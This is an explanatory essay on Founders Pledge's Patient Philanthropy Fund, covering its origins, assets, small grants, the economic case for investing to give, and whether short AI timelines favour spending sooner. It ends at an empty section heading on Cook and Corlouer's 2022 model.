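# The Patient Philanthropy Fund and the case for giving later under short AI timelines

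## What the Patient Philanthropy Fund is and what it has done

A donor can give money to charity now, or invest it and give a larger sum later. Choosing to wait in order to do more good is called investing to give. Patient philanthropy is a form of investing to give in which the donor values future benefits as much as present ones, and may therefore wait decades or even centuries. Founders Pledge, a London-based nonprofit, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 to put this idea into practice. The fund pools donations, invests them in shares and holds them until its managers find an exceptional chance to protect humanity's long-term future.

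The fund's purpose comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future deserve special concern because so many people may live then. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, compares human history to a novel that is still on its first page. Longtermism alone does not imply that donors should wait, though, because a longtermist who thinks the worst dangers are close will want to spend now.

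If AI timelines are short, a fund that plans in decades may have only a few years in which its money can still make a difference. AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasts also include an intelligence explosion, a period when AI that improves AI drives very fast progress.

### Origins

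Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity and advises them on where to give it. By March 2026, its more than 2,000 members had pledged over $12 billion and donated more than $1.8 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* (2026).

Founders Pledge first raised the idea in a January 2020 forum post, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*. The working name was "Legacy Fund", and the post was mainly a request for criticism and legal advice. Founders Pledge thought that, if the law allowed it, a well-governed fund of this kind had a more than 50% chance of being among the best longtermist giving opportunities it knew of. It was already looking for precedents, including the Wellcome Trust, the Nobel Foundation, Islamic waqfs (religious endowments) and the Catholic Church.

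The post also sketched when such a fund should stop waiting. One trigger was an extraordinary opportunity that nobody else would pay for. Another was a sharp rise in the risk of losing the money to a catastrophe or a change in the law.

In October 2020 Founders Pledge published a report, *Investing to Give*, which drew on the economist Philip Trammell's research and concluded that donors can often do more good by waiting. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* explains that the organisation could find no existing vehicle to recommend to members whom the report persuaded, so it built one. The fund opened to the public on 27 October 2021, after nearly two years of preparation (Sjir Hoeijmakers, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, 2021). It started with $1m from founding supporters, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Ignaz Forstmeier, a co-founder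 of the software company Personio.

The fund is legally a special trust, which is money that a charity holds for one stated purpose. The charity is the UK arm of Founders Pledge. It was then called Founders for Good, and it appears as Founders Pledge Ltd in the accounts (Founders Pledge, 2022).

### How the fund works

The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests its money in a single low-cost product, the Vanguard FTSE Global All Cap Index Fund, which holds shares from stock markets around the world. Founders Pledge pays the running costs, so each gift is invested in full.

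Each year the fund makes small grants, totaling less than 1% of its assets, to keep its managers in practice and build a track record. It reserves large grants for what Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* calls "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity". A management committee decides when such a moment has arrived, without a set formula.

At the launch, that committee consisted of Trammell, Hoeijmakers, the investor Luke Ding and Max Daniel, who then worked at the research foundation Forethought. Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, joined later. Founders Pledge still listed these five on the fund's page in November 2026, but with outdated job titles, so the membership may be out of date too. It listed Trammell and Vivalt as affiliates of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which closed at the end of July 2025. Trammell is now a senior researcher at Epoch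 AI, which studies the course of AI, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, according to Epoch AI's profile *Phil Trammell*. Hoeijmakers has been chief executive of Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, since November 2024, according to its profile *Sjir Hoeijmakers*. Ding remains a trustee of Founders Pledge.

Daniel's move is the most striking, because he is one of the five people in charge of a fund designed to give later. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists him on its "Short Timelines Special Projects" team in its profile *Max Daniel*. The team starts projects that seem especially important if transformative AI comes soon.

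Founders Pledge divided the fund's growth into four phases. The launch phase ran up to $1m and covered the legal and administrative work. Between $1m and $10m the fund makes its first small grants, adds a committee member or two and publishes updated research on patient philanthropy. From $10m to $100m it can invest more widely, including in assets chosen partly because they serve its mission. At $100m it leaves Founders Pledge and becomes an independent charity with its own staff. It can also leave after ten years if it holds at least $10m.

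A reader of the launch announcement asked where these numbers came from. Hoeijmakers replied that they would "always be somewhat arbitrary", but he gave reasons for each:

- $1m seemed achievable from early conversations with donors, and it was large enough for a member to feel comfortable adding $100,000 or more.
- $10m is roughly the size at which a fund can start to buy stakes in private companies, given the transaction costs, the risks and the difficulty of getting access to such deals.
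- $100m opens every kind of investment and could pay for the fund's own staff. It is also more than the board of Founders Pledge would want to be responsible for.

The ten-year rule had a different purpose. Founders Pledge wanted to commit itself clearly to letting the fund go at some point.

Since 2022 the fund has had a sister fund, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers many of the same dangers but gives its money away as it comes in. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* uses the example of a pandemic to show how the two might cooperate. The sister fund's managers would already know the field and could direct the patient fund's larger reserve to the organisations that mattered most. Donors have more reason to choose the patient fund if they expect high investment returns or a future crisis that demands hundreds of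 millions of dollars at once, and more reason to choose the sister fund if they expect the main threats soon and think present work can reduce them.

### Assets and growth

By its third anniversary in November 2024, the fund had received £1.52m ($1.97m) in donations and held about £1.99m ($2.58m), according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). The £470,000 gain was about 30% of the money donated, but this is only a rough measure of investment performance because donations arrived at different times after the first investment in February 2022.

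Two years later, in November 2026, Founders Pledge reported a balance of $3,249,320, or £2,406,904. The balance had risen 21% in sterling since the anniversary, about what a 10% annual return would produce without new donations. Either donors have added little since 2024 or the investments have returned less than 10% a year.

In 2024 Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10m "within the next couple of years", but it fell far short. Founders Pledge assumes that shares return 7% a year after inflation, roughly the American average over the past century. By this report's calculation, five years of growth at that rate, with no new gifts, would turn $3.25m into about $4.6m (a factor of 1.07⁵, or about 1.40) by the fund's tenth anniversary in October 2031. That is less than half of what the fund needs to become independent under the ten-year rule.

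The $10m threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so a higher rate of return might be a fairer test, but even 10% a year would grow the fund to only $5.2m. The fund would need to earn about 25% a year to reach $10m from investment alone. At 7%, donors would have to add almost $1m a year, and they gave about $2m in total over the first three years. Without further donations, a fund growing at 7% would reach $10m in about 2043.

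This doesn't put the money at risk, because under the 2021 terms a fund that misses the threshold stays inside Founders Pledge. But it does mean that much of the growth so far has come from fundraising, and that compounding alone is too slow to matter much within a decade. Founders Pledge projected that $2m with no further gifts would grow to $16m by 2054 and $128m by 2084.

### The grants so far

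The fund has never made a large grant. Its four small ones come to just under $12,000.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | $2,000 | An analysis of funding for nuclear security |
| September 2023 | Longview Philanthropy | $2,000 | A pooled fund for work on catastrophic risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons |
| August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $2,600 | UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology |
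| September 2025 | METR | $5,393 | Tests of what AI systems can do on their own, and of how long a task they can complete |

The 2022 grant was a practice run for responding to an emergency. The MacArthur Foundation, a major funder of work on nuclear security, was leaving the field, and the fund exists partly to respond when a big donor leaves suddenly. The committee asked researchers at Founders Pledge whether it should step in. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* recounts that they advised against giving the money to an organisation that works on nuclear risk, because a gift of $2,000 would have been mostly symbolic. They suggested using it to find out whether any important project was in danger. If none was, other donors could spend their money elsewhere instead of filling the coming shortfall, which the researchers roughly estimated at more than $7m.

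The fund paid Alex Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, to write a short analysis. She estimated the funding gap at about $5m a year after 2023 if no other major funder arrived. She thought philanthropists had neglected the field for years, so restoring the old level of funding would not be enough. But she also thought some organisations had survived on "philanthropic life support", and that their closure might help the field.

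Founders Pledge concluded from the exercise that other fields need a database of who funds whom, like the one that made this gap easy to measure. It also concluded that a donor who arrives in a funding crisis has unusual power to reshape a field, because grantees looking for new money are more willing to change. The researchers wanted more numbers than Toma's account contained, and proposed that the fund run quick forecasting tournaments in a future crisis. The exercise was useful preparation for a fund that may have to move fast, but the fund's entire balance, even in November 2026, would not have covered one year of the gap that Toma described.

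The 2025 grant went to METR, a nonprofit that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The grant was the largest of the four, at about 0.2% of the fund's assets. Founders Pledge describes 2025 as "a quiet year" and says that safeguarding the long-term future should look like this. The sister fund granted $1.67m to ten organisations that year, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

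### The objection that foundations already hoard money

Three weeks after the launch, Philip Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*, argued in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that the world already has plenty of patient money. Trillions of dollars sit in private portfolios, foundation endowments and donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors set aside money for charity and choose the recipients later. Rojc thought COVID and climate change had revealed a shortage of moral and political will to spend that wealth, which more savings would not fix. Even $100m left to compound for decades would come to no more than today's richest people can commit on a whim. He called the fund "kind of superfluous" and suggested that it pick one threat at the outset, so that its managers could learn a single field well and its small yearly grants could support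 the careers of researchers in that field.

Two weeks earlier, in Vox's *A charity that won't pay out for centuries* (2021), Trammell had answered a related objection, that the money should go to present needs. He agreed that problems like poverty deserve donations today, but he thought patient longtermist giving was so neglected that more money should move towards it. He hoped it would become normal for everyone to "chip in a little bit for insurance".

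This does not quite answer Rojc's point that the insurance fund already exists and nobody will pay out. A better reply is that idle wealth is different from committed wealth. Most endowments serve other missions, and their trustees have not promised to release them for the sake of future generations. When MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security, the field was left short of money even though the foundation was still rich. Trammell expected his fund to do the most good in such cases, when need rises suddenly or funding falls.

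Rojc was right about the fund's size, though, as its balance five years later shows. His advice about the small grants was also good. The committee has spread four payments of a few thousand dollars across several fields, and has learned less from them than it might have from a steady commitment to one field. It has not yet faced a crisis that it judged worth a large grant, so nobody knows whether it would spend more readily than the foundations Rojc had in mind.

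## The arguments for investing now and giving later

The fund is based on two arguments. Founders Pledge estimated in 2020 that a donor who waits ten years will do about nine times as much good, on average, as one who gives today, mainly because researchers will know more about where to give. Trammell's argument depends less on new knowledge. He thinks most funders are too impatient, so a patient donor can do more good by letting them spend first.

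### Mary's choice

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) centres on an imaginary member, Mary, who has $1m and wants to do as much long-term good as she can. She can give the money now to the best opportunity available, or put it in a fund that tracks the stock market and give it to the best opportunity in ten years' time. Founders Pledge compared the two by multiplying three factors:

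impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

A ratio above 1 means waiting does more good. Persistence is the share of the money Mary can expect to reach good projects. It allows for the chance that she loses the money and for value drift, the risk that whoever controls it later no longer shares her aims. The last factor compares what a dollar achieves at the best opportunity in ten years with what it achieves today.

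Suppose that Mary's shares double in value and that 95% of the money persists. The first two factors then multiply to 1.9, so waiting is better unless the best opportunities become less than about half as cost-effective as they are now. American shares typically double over a decade, but that is before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the doubled money buys only 64% more, and giving now is better if cost-effectiveness falls by a little over a third.

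Founders Pledge put a range of values on each factor and found a 70% chance that waiting does more good than giving now. The mean ratio was 9, and the 90% interval ran from 0.1 to nearly 40. The mean is so high because the ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. A lognormal, a lopsided curve that often describes the product of several uncertain numbers, approximates the result fairly well. With the same 90% interval, it has a mean of about 10.5 but a median of only 2, and the top tenth of outcomes account for about 70% of the mean. Mary therefore roughly doubles her impact in the typical case, and the mean of 9 comes mostly from a small chance that she multiplies it many times over.

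That small chance comes mostly from exogenous learning, meaning improvements in knowledge of where to give that happen whether or not Mary gives now. Founders Pledge took its figures for financial returns from stock market history but relied on a survey of experts for cost-effectiveness. Most of the experts expected learning to outweigh anything that might make good opportunities scarcer, such as more donors with the same aims. Many saw a meaningful chance that learning would make giving more than ten times as cost-effective within the decade.

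Founders Pledge conceded that the experts disagreed, that the survey's sample and method had important limitations, and that new donors might use up the best opportunities faster than researchers find better ones. It also ran the comparison for donors with nearer-term aims. For helping people alive today, the mean ratio was 2.1, with a 50% chance that waiting is better. For reducing animal suffering, it was 4.2, with a 60% chance. Founders Pledge thought the ratio for people was probably lower because development economists have studied the subject for decades, so learning is now slower.

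Yet even there, learning or something like it had been fast. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (Dickens 2020) collected yearly estimates from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help poor people most cost-effectively. The estimated cost of doing as much good as saving one life through its most cost-effective charity fell from $2,066 in 2012 to $443 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Dickens warned against taking such figures literally and thought the later gains came mainly from a charity that had cut the cost of deworming a child. Still, a donor who waited would have benefited whatever the cause.

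Dickens did not know whether opportunities in other fields would improve or disappear, and thought either could happen at 10% a year. Over Mary's ten years, the first rate multiplies cost-effectiveness by 2.6 and the second multiplies it by 0.35, a difference large enough to reverse the answer. The mean of nine is therefore only as reliable as the experts' guesses about a young field of research. Founders Pledge itself could not "confidently claim" that waiting beats giving today, and only advised members to consider making waiting part of their philanthropy.

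### Investment-like giving

Mary could also spend her $1m on investment-like giving, which Founders Pledge deliberately left out of the model. Such giving consists of grants that mainly increase the money or people available for good work later, such as funding for a campaign that persuades other rich people to invest for charity. Founders Pledge thought these grants could grow as fast as shares or faster. They also benefit from exogenous learning, because the new donors will choose their causes later too.

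This is the most serious gap in the model. Michael Aird, a researcher who commented on a draft, called it the main reason he remained unsure about waiting. A reader asked whether helping poor people might also count, since their gains compound. Hoeijmakers (2020) replied in *Investing to Give*, the forum version of the report, that the category was much narrower. The gains have to go to whatever turns out to be the best opportunity later, but a family that escapes poverty will not usually spend its income that way.

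Trammell accepts that recruitment can be a form of investment, but in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that donors easily overestimate the returns. The recruits may spend everything the following year. And while a new factory adds to the world's wealth, a fundraiser only moves existing wealth, often from people who already leaned towards the same causes. If Mary's campaign brings in $3m over ten years, but the new donors would have given half of it to similar work anyway, the real gain is $1.5m, less than the $2m she would have if her shares doubled.

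Wiblin raised a different worry, that a movement which spent all its money on growth would look like a Ponzi scheme. Trammell answered that growth eventually stops being worthwhile, because once a group is rich enough, extra money adds so little to its impact that it does better to start spending. He agreed that some early spending makes sense, if only for what the group learns from it. None of this shows whether recruitment grows faster than shares, and the answer probably depends on the campaign. A donor who knows of a good campaign has a strong reason to prefer it to the fund.

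### Watch then pounce

Mary has to spend her money after exactly ten years, but a real donor who invests can still give next year or in thirty years, whereas a gift is final. Founders Pledge calls this flexibility option value. Waiting might be right even if the ten-year ratio were below 1, because another date might be better. Waiting also gives a donor time to learn more about when to give.

The main use of this freedom is a strategy called "watch then pounce", in which a donor holds money until an unusually good opportunity appears, then spends heavily. This can do more good than giving at once, even without investment returns. Suppose a fund only keeps pace with inflation and has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, but there is also a 5% chance each year of finding a grant ten times as good as an ordinary one. A donor who waits for that grant does 8.3 times as much good, on average,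 as one who gives at once. But if the yearly chance of finding such a grant is only 1% and the yearly risk of loss is 10%, the figure drops to 0.83, and giving at once does more good.

COVID-19 spread around the world between Trammell's interview and its publication in March 2020, and Wiblin and colleagues asked him whether patient donors should now spend. He thought probably not, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors would pay to address that kind of problem anyway. He would wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

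Founders Pledge meant its advice for individual donors and thought it less valid for budgets above $100m. A donor that large affects how much good giving and investing happens worldwide, and runs into diminishing returns if it spends too much in one year. Founders Pledge also argued that a limited reserve can capture most of the value of watch then pounce. Neither point counts against a fund with $3.2m, because its more likely problem is finding a great opportunity it can't afford.

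### Other people's impatience

Trammell's own argument starts from pure time preference, which is valuing a benefit less just because it comes later. Most people seem to discount benefits to themselves this way, and especially benefits to their descendants. The forum post *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference") gives an example in which investors demand a return of 7% a year. Of that, 2 percentage points compensate them for their impatience. The other 5 match the yearly rise in the cost of making someone better off, since people are getting richer and an extra dollar does less for them. A philanthropist who does not share the impatience can invest at 7%, give next year and do about 2% more good than by giving now.

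Compound interest can exaggerate the benefit of waiting. In this example, $1 invested at 7% a year becomes $868 after a century, but the cost of helping people rises 131-fold, so the patient donor does 6.6 times as much good. The advantage may be smaller still, because part of the return on shares compensates investors for risk. Wiblin added that long records usually come from countries whose stock markets survived, and leave out those, such as Russia's, that went to zero. Trammell agreed, and for that reason used a lower figure than 7% in his own examples.

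He gave Wiblin and colleagues a clearer sign of impatience from the property market. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can pay the remaining 10% to own the land permanently after the lease ends.

Trammell concedes that the argument fails if donors ought to be impatient too, but few philosophers think they should be. Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, though he acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea.

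Yarrow Bouchard (2025) makes a more practical objection in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. Bouchard argues that poor people who want money in a century can invest a gift themselves, and that donors should respect their choice if they would rather spend it now. Bouchard also tries to show that waiting saves fewer lives. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million people today. The same money would grow to $8.68 trillion if invested at 7% for a century. But if poor countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save fewer than 1.2 million people.

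Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than those people would choose to be. He also pointed out that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than today, not that a hundred years is the right wait. Bouchard's numbers are consistent with that. If the money kept earning 7% while the cost of saving a life rose by 2% a year, the invested money would overtake the immediate gift after about ten more years. But that would require 110 years of 7% returns with no losses, and everyone the money could have saved in the meantime would be dead.

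In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models what happens when patient and impatient funders pay for the same thing. He assumes a single public good, a fixed budget for each funder, and diminishing returns, so each extra dollar in a given year does less than the one before. The impatient funder spends heavily at the start, so extra money from anyone else would do little then. In the simplest versions of the model, the patient funder invests its whole budget at first and takes over the spending later. The impatient funder gains from moving first, because it can spend even faster if it knows someone else will cover the later years.

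Patience matters most for a funder with a small share of the total budget. When impatient funders hold nearly all the money, they leave little for later years, and the first dollars spent in those years do the most good. Trammell found that, as the patient funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, its advantage over a similar funder forced to act less patiently typically grows without limit. In an earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell considered a more general case, in which costs, returns and discount rates change over time, and concluded that patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

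The wait can be very long. In the forum thread *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current…*, Trammell considered a narrow cause with one other funder, equally rich but about as impatient as most people. He thought the patient funder should start spending after about fifty years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggested waiting something like a thousand years, but admitted that such a fund would probably not last that long.

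The assumptions matter more for some causes than for others. The 2021 model assumes fixed budgets, which rules out recruitment, so it cannot compare saving with investment-like giving. It also treats the public good as equally useful in every year, whereas a longtermist may think that one dangerous decade matters more than the following century. Making people better off becomes more expensive as they get richer, but nobody knows whether preventing a catastrophe also becomes more expensive over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how that cost changes. *“Patient vs urgent longtermism” has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* denies that Trammell's argument carries over straightforwardly to longtermist giving, and leans towards spending now, though without much confidence. The Patient Philanthropy Fund exists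 to protect the long-term future, so these doubts about longtermist giving are the weakest point in applying Trammell's argument to it.

### How fast a lone funder should spend

A donor who is the only funder of a cause cannot rely on anyone else to cover the early years, and should spend something every year. Dickens gives a rule for how much, based on the work of the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and credits Trammell with this version of it:

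share of the fund to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/η

Here r is the yearly return on investments. The discount rate, δ, is how much the donor marks down future spending each year, mainly because the money might become useless. The last term, η, measures how fast returns to spending diminish. Doubling a year's spending halves the value of an extra dollar that year if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

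A dollar held back for a year grows by r but loses δ to risk, so waiting gains r − δ. The donor should therefore raise spending each year just fast enough for diminishing returns to cancel that gain, which means by (r − δ)/η a year. For spending to keep growing at that rate, the fund must grow at the same rate, so the rule lets the donor spend only the return left over after that growth.

With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, the rule gives these results:

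| η | Yearly growth in spending | Share of the fund to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% |

The faster returns diminish, the more evenly the donor should spread the money over time, so the more they should spend now. In this example the rule fails if η is 0.8 or less, because returns then diminish so slowly that waiting a little longer is always better, and the donor never spends.

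The Patient Philanthropy Fund pays out less than 1% of its assets a year, below every figure in the table. Such a low rate makes sense only if other donors are already spending too quickly on the same causes, as Trammell believes, or if its managers can expect to learn a great deal by waiting.

Everything that might destroy the money, or turn it to other purposes, raises δ. Dickens made rough estimates of the main risks:

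| Risk | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| AI that makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Seizure of assets by a government | 0% to 0.05% |
| Failure or value drift of an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift of an individual donor | 10% |

The figure for seizure comes from stock market history. Between 1900 and 2018, only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized investors' assets nationwide, both after communist revolutions. But a very rich fund might be a more tempting target than an ordinary investor. Bouchard thinks that even a country like England would almost certainly outlaw patient philanthropy if foundations grew as large as the projections imply. Trammell accepts that the risk may rise with a fund's size, though a large fund could also split up or spend more on legal protection.

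The 0.5% for institutions is Trammell's "very tentative" estimate. He based it on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years whose founders meant them to last. These institutions tended to keep to their values for about 200 years. Medieval religious orders, for example, often began with vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then founded stricter branches, but the old order kept the money. At 0.5% a year, a fund has a 78% chance of lasting the fifty years that Trammell suggested for a narrow cause, and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand.

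Individuals drift much faster. Dickens based his 10% on surveys of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. One survey suggested that only about 60% were still involved after four or five years. This weakens another of Bouchard's objections, that donors can keep their own money ready for an emergency and don't need a special foundation, because a trustworthy institution can wait much longer than an individual. By the lone funder's rule, with a 5% return, someone with a discount rate of 10% should give away 10% of their savings a year if η is 1, and 7.5% if η is 2.

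Dickens put the total for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3% a year, before allowing for changes in the quality of opportunities. The upper figures in his table add up to 3.75%, and the overlap between AI and extinction explains only a small part of the difference. He thought learning could push the total below zero in neglected fields, in which case a donor should postpone spending until the learning slows. In a later post, *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, he conceded that direct estimates of these risks are speculative and tried instead to work backwards from the returns ordinary investors demand.

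If η is 1, the share of its money an institution should spend each year is δ, which is 0.5% at the bottom of Dickens's range and 2.3% at the top. Nearly all of that difference comes from AI.

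## The argument that short AI timelines favour spending now

In 2020 Dickens put the yearly chance that AI would make money useless at 3% or less. A panel of experts now gives dates that imply about 3%, and some forecasters give dates that imply nearer 10%. At risks like these a donor who worries about AI has reason to spend soon, provided that four things are true:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within years.
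2. Once it arrives, money can do little to shape the outcome.
3. Some important work has to happen beforehand, so nobody can buy it later.
4. Ordinary investment returns are too small to make up for the risk of waiting.

### How soon transformative AI might arrive

Dickens returned to the subject to decide how much to give each year from his donor-advised fund, where he had put much of his money from a job at a technology startup. His *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) assumes a median of seven years until the "singularity", after which he expects his money not to matter. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar timeline in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 50% by 2034, with 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045.

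Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) gave 2047. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

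The 2033 and 2050 dates refer to different milestones, so the gap between them is not purely a disagreement about speed. AI that automates AI research might set off a singularity before any system could outdo professionals in every occupation. If the singularity is instead the later event, as it sounds like it would be, the disagreement is even larger than the gap between the dates.

Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the number of years to the median turns each date into a constant yearly risk:

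| Milestone | Median date | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity (Dickens's assumption) | 2033 | 9.9% |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 8.7% |
| AGI, superforecasters | 2047 | 3.3% |
| AGI, experts | 2050 | 2.9% |

The experts' figure falls to about 2% a year after allowing for the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. On average, they also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much to society as agriculture did. That milestone is closer to the usual meaning of transformative AI, and the 35% chance works out at about 3% a year.

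Some evidence suggests that the panel expects AI progress to be too slow. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks public forecasters, and all who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Only one had done so during 2025, however, so opinion can change direction within a year.

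Under the lone funder's spending rule with η = 1, the share to spend each year equals the discount rate. If AI were the only risk, a donor who expects the singularity in seven years should spend about 10% of the fund each year, and one who accepts the experts' date should spend about 3%. So the first premise is plausible, but how much it matters depends heavily on whose forecast the donor believes.

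### What money can do afterwards

In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist who posts as ScienceMon (2025) gave the simplest case for the second premise. ScienceMon argued that in 2040 there will be nobody left to help if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need much help if it goes wonderfully. ScienceMon therefore leaned towards giving more to global health now.

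Caleb Maresca replied that there are many outcomes in between. AI could replace most human labour, making people with capital rich while billions without savings need assistance. Animals might still need help even if AI goes well for humans. In either case, a donor who had saved would have more to give. Tristan Cook, who had modelled the timing of AI safety spending in 2022, thought capital would probably not be useful. He considered human extinction or disempowerment the most likely result, and suspected that most good outcomes would be so strange that no one could predict what private wealth could do in them.

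Maresca's reply works well for donors who want to relieve poverty. It does less for the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which has to use its money to change the long-term future, not just to buy things in it. Jackson Wagner raised a more relevant point in the same discussion. Unless AI takes control within hours or weeks, there will probably be a transition period in which ordinary people can still influence events and will know better which problems matter. But by then everyone else will have noticed those problems too, so they will be less neglected.

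The deadline for spending may therefore fall some time after AGI arrives. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* goes further and argues for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion itself. An older model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also gave some value to money left over after AGI. The second premise is probably right about the period long after AGI, but much less certain for the first few years.

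### Work that has to happen first

EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 because it thought the field was short of organisations. Money is useful only if someone can hire people and run projects with it, and new organisations need founders and time. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what philanthropists intend to spend. If she is even roughly right, a donor who waits will be giving when money is plentiful, to a field that may have too few organisations able to use it.

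Physical projects can also be slow. A commenter on the forum version of Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* mentioned growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter wanted this work done well before AGI because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics rises as AGI approaches. The post itself suggests that a large donor give 30% to 50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, or roughly 9% to 15% a year.

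In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assumed that doubling the research budget normally speeds up the growth of safety research by 23%, but by only about 4% in the last half-year before AGI. By then, useful work may be possible only inside a few secure laboratories, and people may care less about being paid. These figures are guesses, and Cook wrote that he had sometimes spent only five minutes on a parameter.

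Their results also gave savers some support. Their measure of success rose by 36% with a "fire alarm", meaning six months' clear warning in which funders spend a tenth of their money, and by 56% with a year's warning and a fifth of the money. Trammell later noticed that the value of last-minute spending depended on the units in which the model counted money, and Cook accepted that this part of the model was flawed. Keeping some money back for a warning is still reasonable if the funder can recognise one.

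### What ordinary returns can make up for

At 5% a year after inflation, $1 grows to $1.41 in seven years. If there is an even chance that AI has made the money useless by then, its expected value is 70 cents. Over the 24 years to the experts' median date, the same dollar grows to $3.23 and its expected value is $1.61. Waiting breaks even with spending now if the median date is about 14 years away, or about 10 years away if shares return the 7% that Founders Pledge assumes.

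So the fourth premise holds for someone who agrees with Dickens or Alexander, but not for someone who agrees with the panel. Exogenous learning could make waiting worthwhile even under the short forecast, but the best opportunities would have to become about 5% more cost-effective every year to cover the shortfall. The patience of other donors matters less here, because the patient donor in the earlier example gained 2% for each year of waiting, or only 15% over seven years.

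### Dickens's model

Spending 10% a year may still be too slow if the median timeline is seven years. A fund that earns 5% a year and pays out 10% of its balance would hold about 70% of its original value after seven years, by which time there is an even chance that the money is useless. The rule gives this result because it assumes a constant risk, so the donor's chance of a long future never changes.

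Dickens built his 2026 model differently. Early donations can compound, because they help a field to grow, and late ones benefit from better information. He was unsure which effect was larger, so he decided that if he knew the date of the singularity he would give the same amount every year until then. Since he doesn't know it, he divides his money among the possible dates according to their probability:

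share of starting wealth to give in year t = sum of p(n)/n over every n from t onwards

Here p(n) is the probability that the singularity comes n years from now. Suppose it is equally likely to come in five years or ten. Dickens would then spread half his money evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten, which means giving 15% of his starting wealth each year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the singularity comes in five years, a quarter of the money will still be unspent.

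Uncertainty about the date makes the donor spend faster, because moving the date earlier raises the early payments by more than moving it later by the same amount reduces them. The two dates average seven and a half years away, and a donor certain of that date would give only 13.3% a year.

In the full version, Dickens spread the probability of a singularity over many dates, first with a lognormal curve and then with a Pareto curve, which gives more weight to very long waits. Both curves had a median of seven years and gave payments of around 20% in the first year, falling afterwards. He recommends repeating the calculation before each donation, because every year without a singularity changes the odds.

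The largest omission is investment returns. Dickens normally assumes 5% after inflation, but he thinks including returns would change little over so short a period, and he doubted a commenter's suggestion that AI-focused funds would keep earning far more. He also left out a gradual takeoff, in which money slowly becomes less useful. The equal yearly payments are also an assumption, and they don't suit a donor with a firm view on whether early or late grants do more good.

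### What Cook and Corlouer found in 2022

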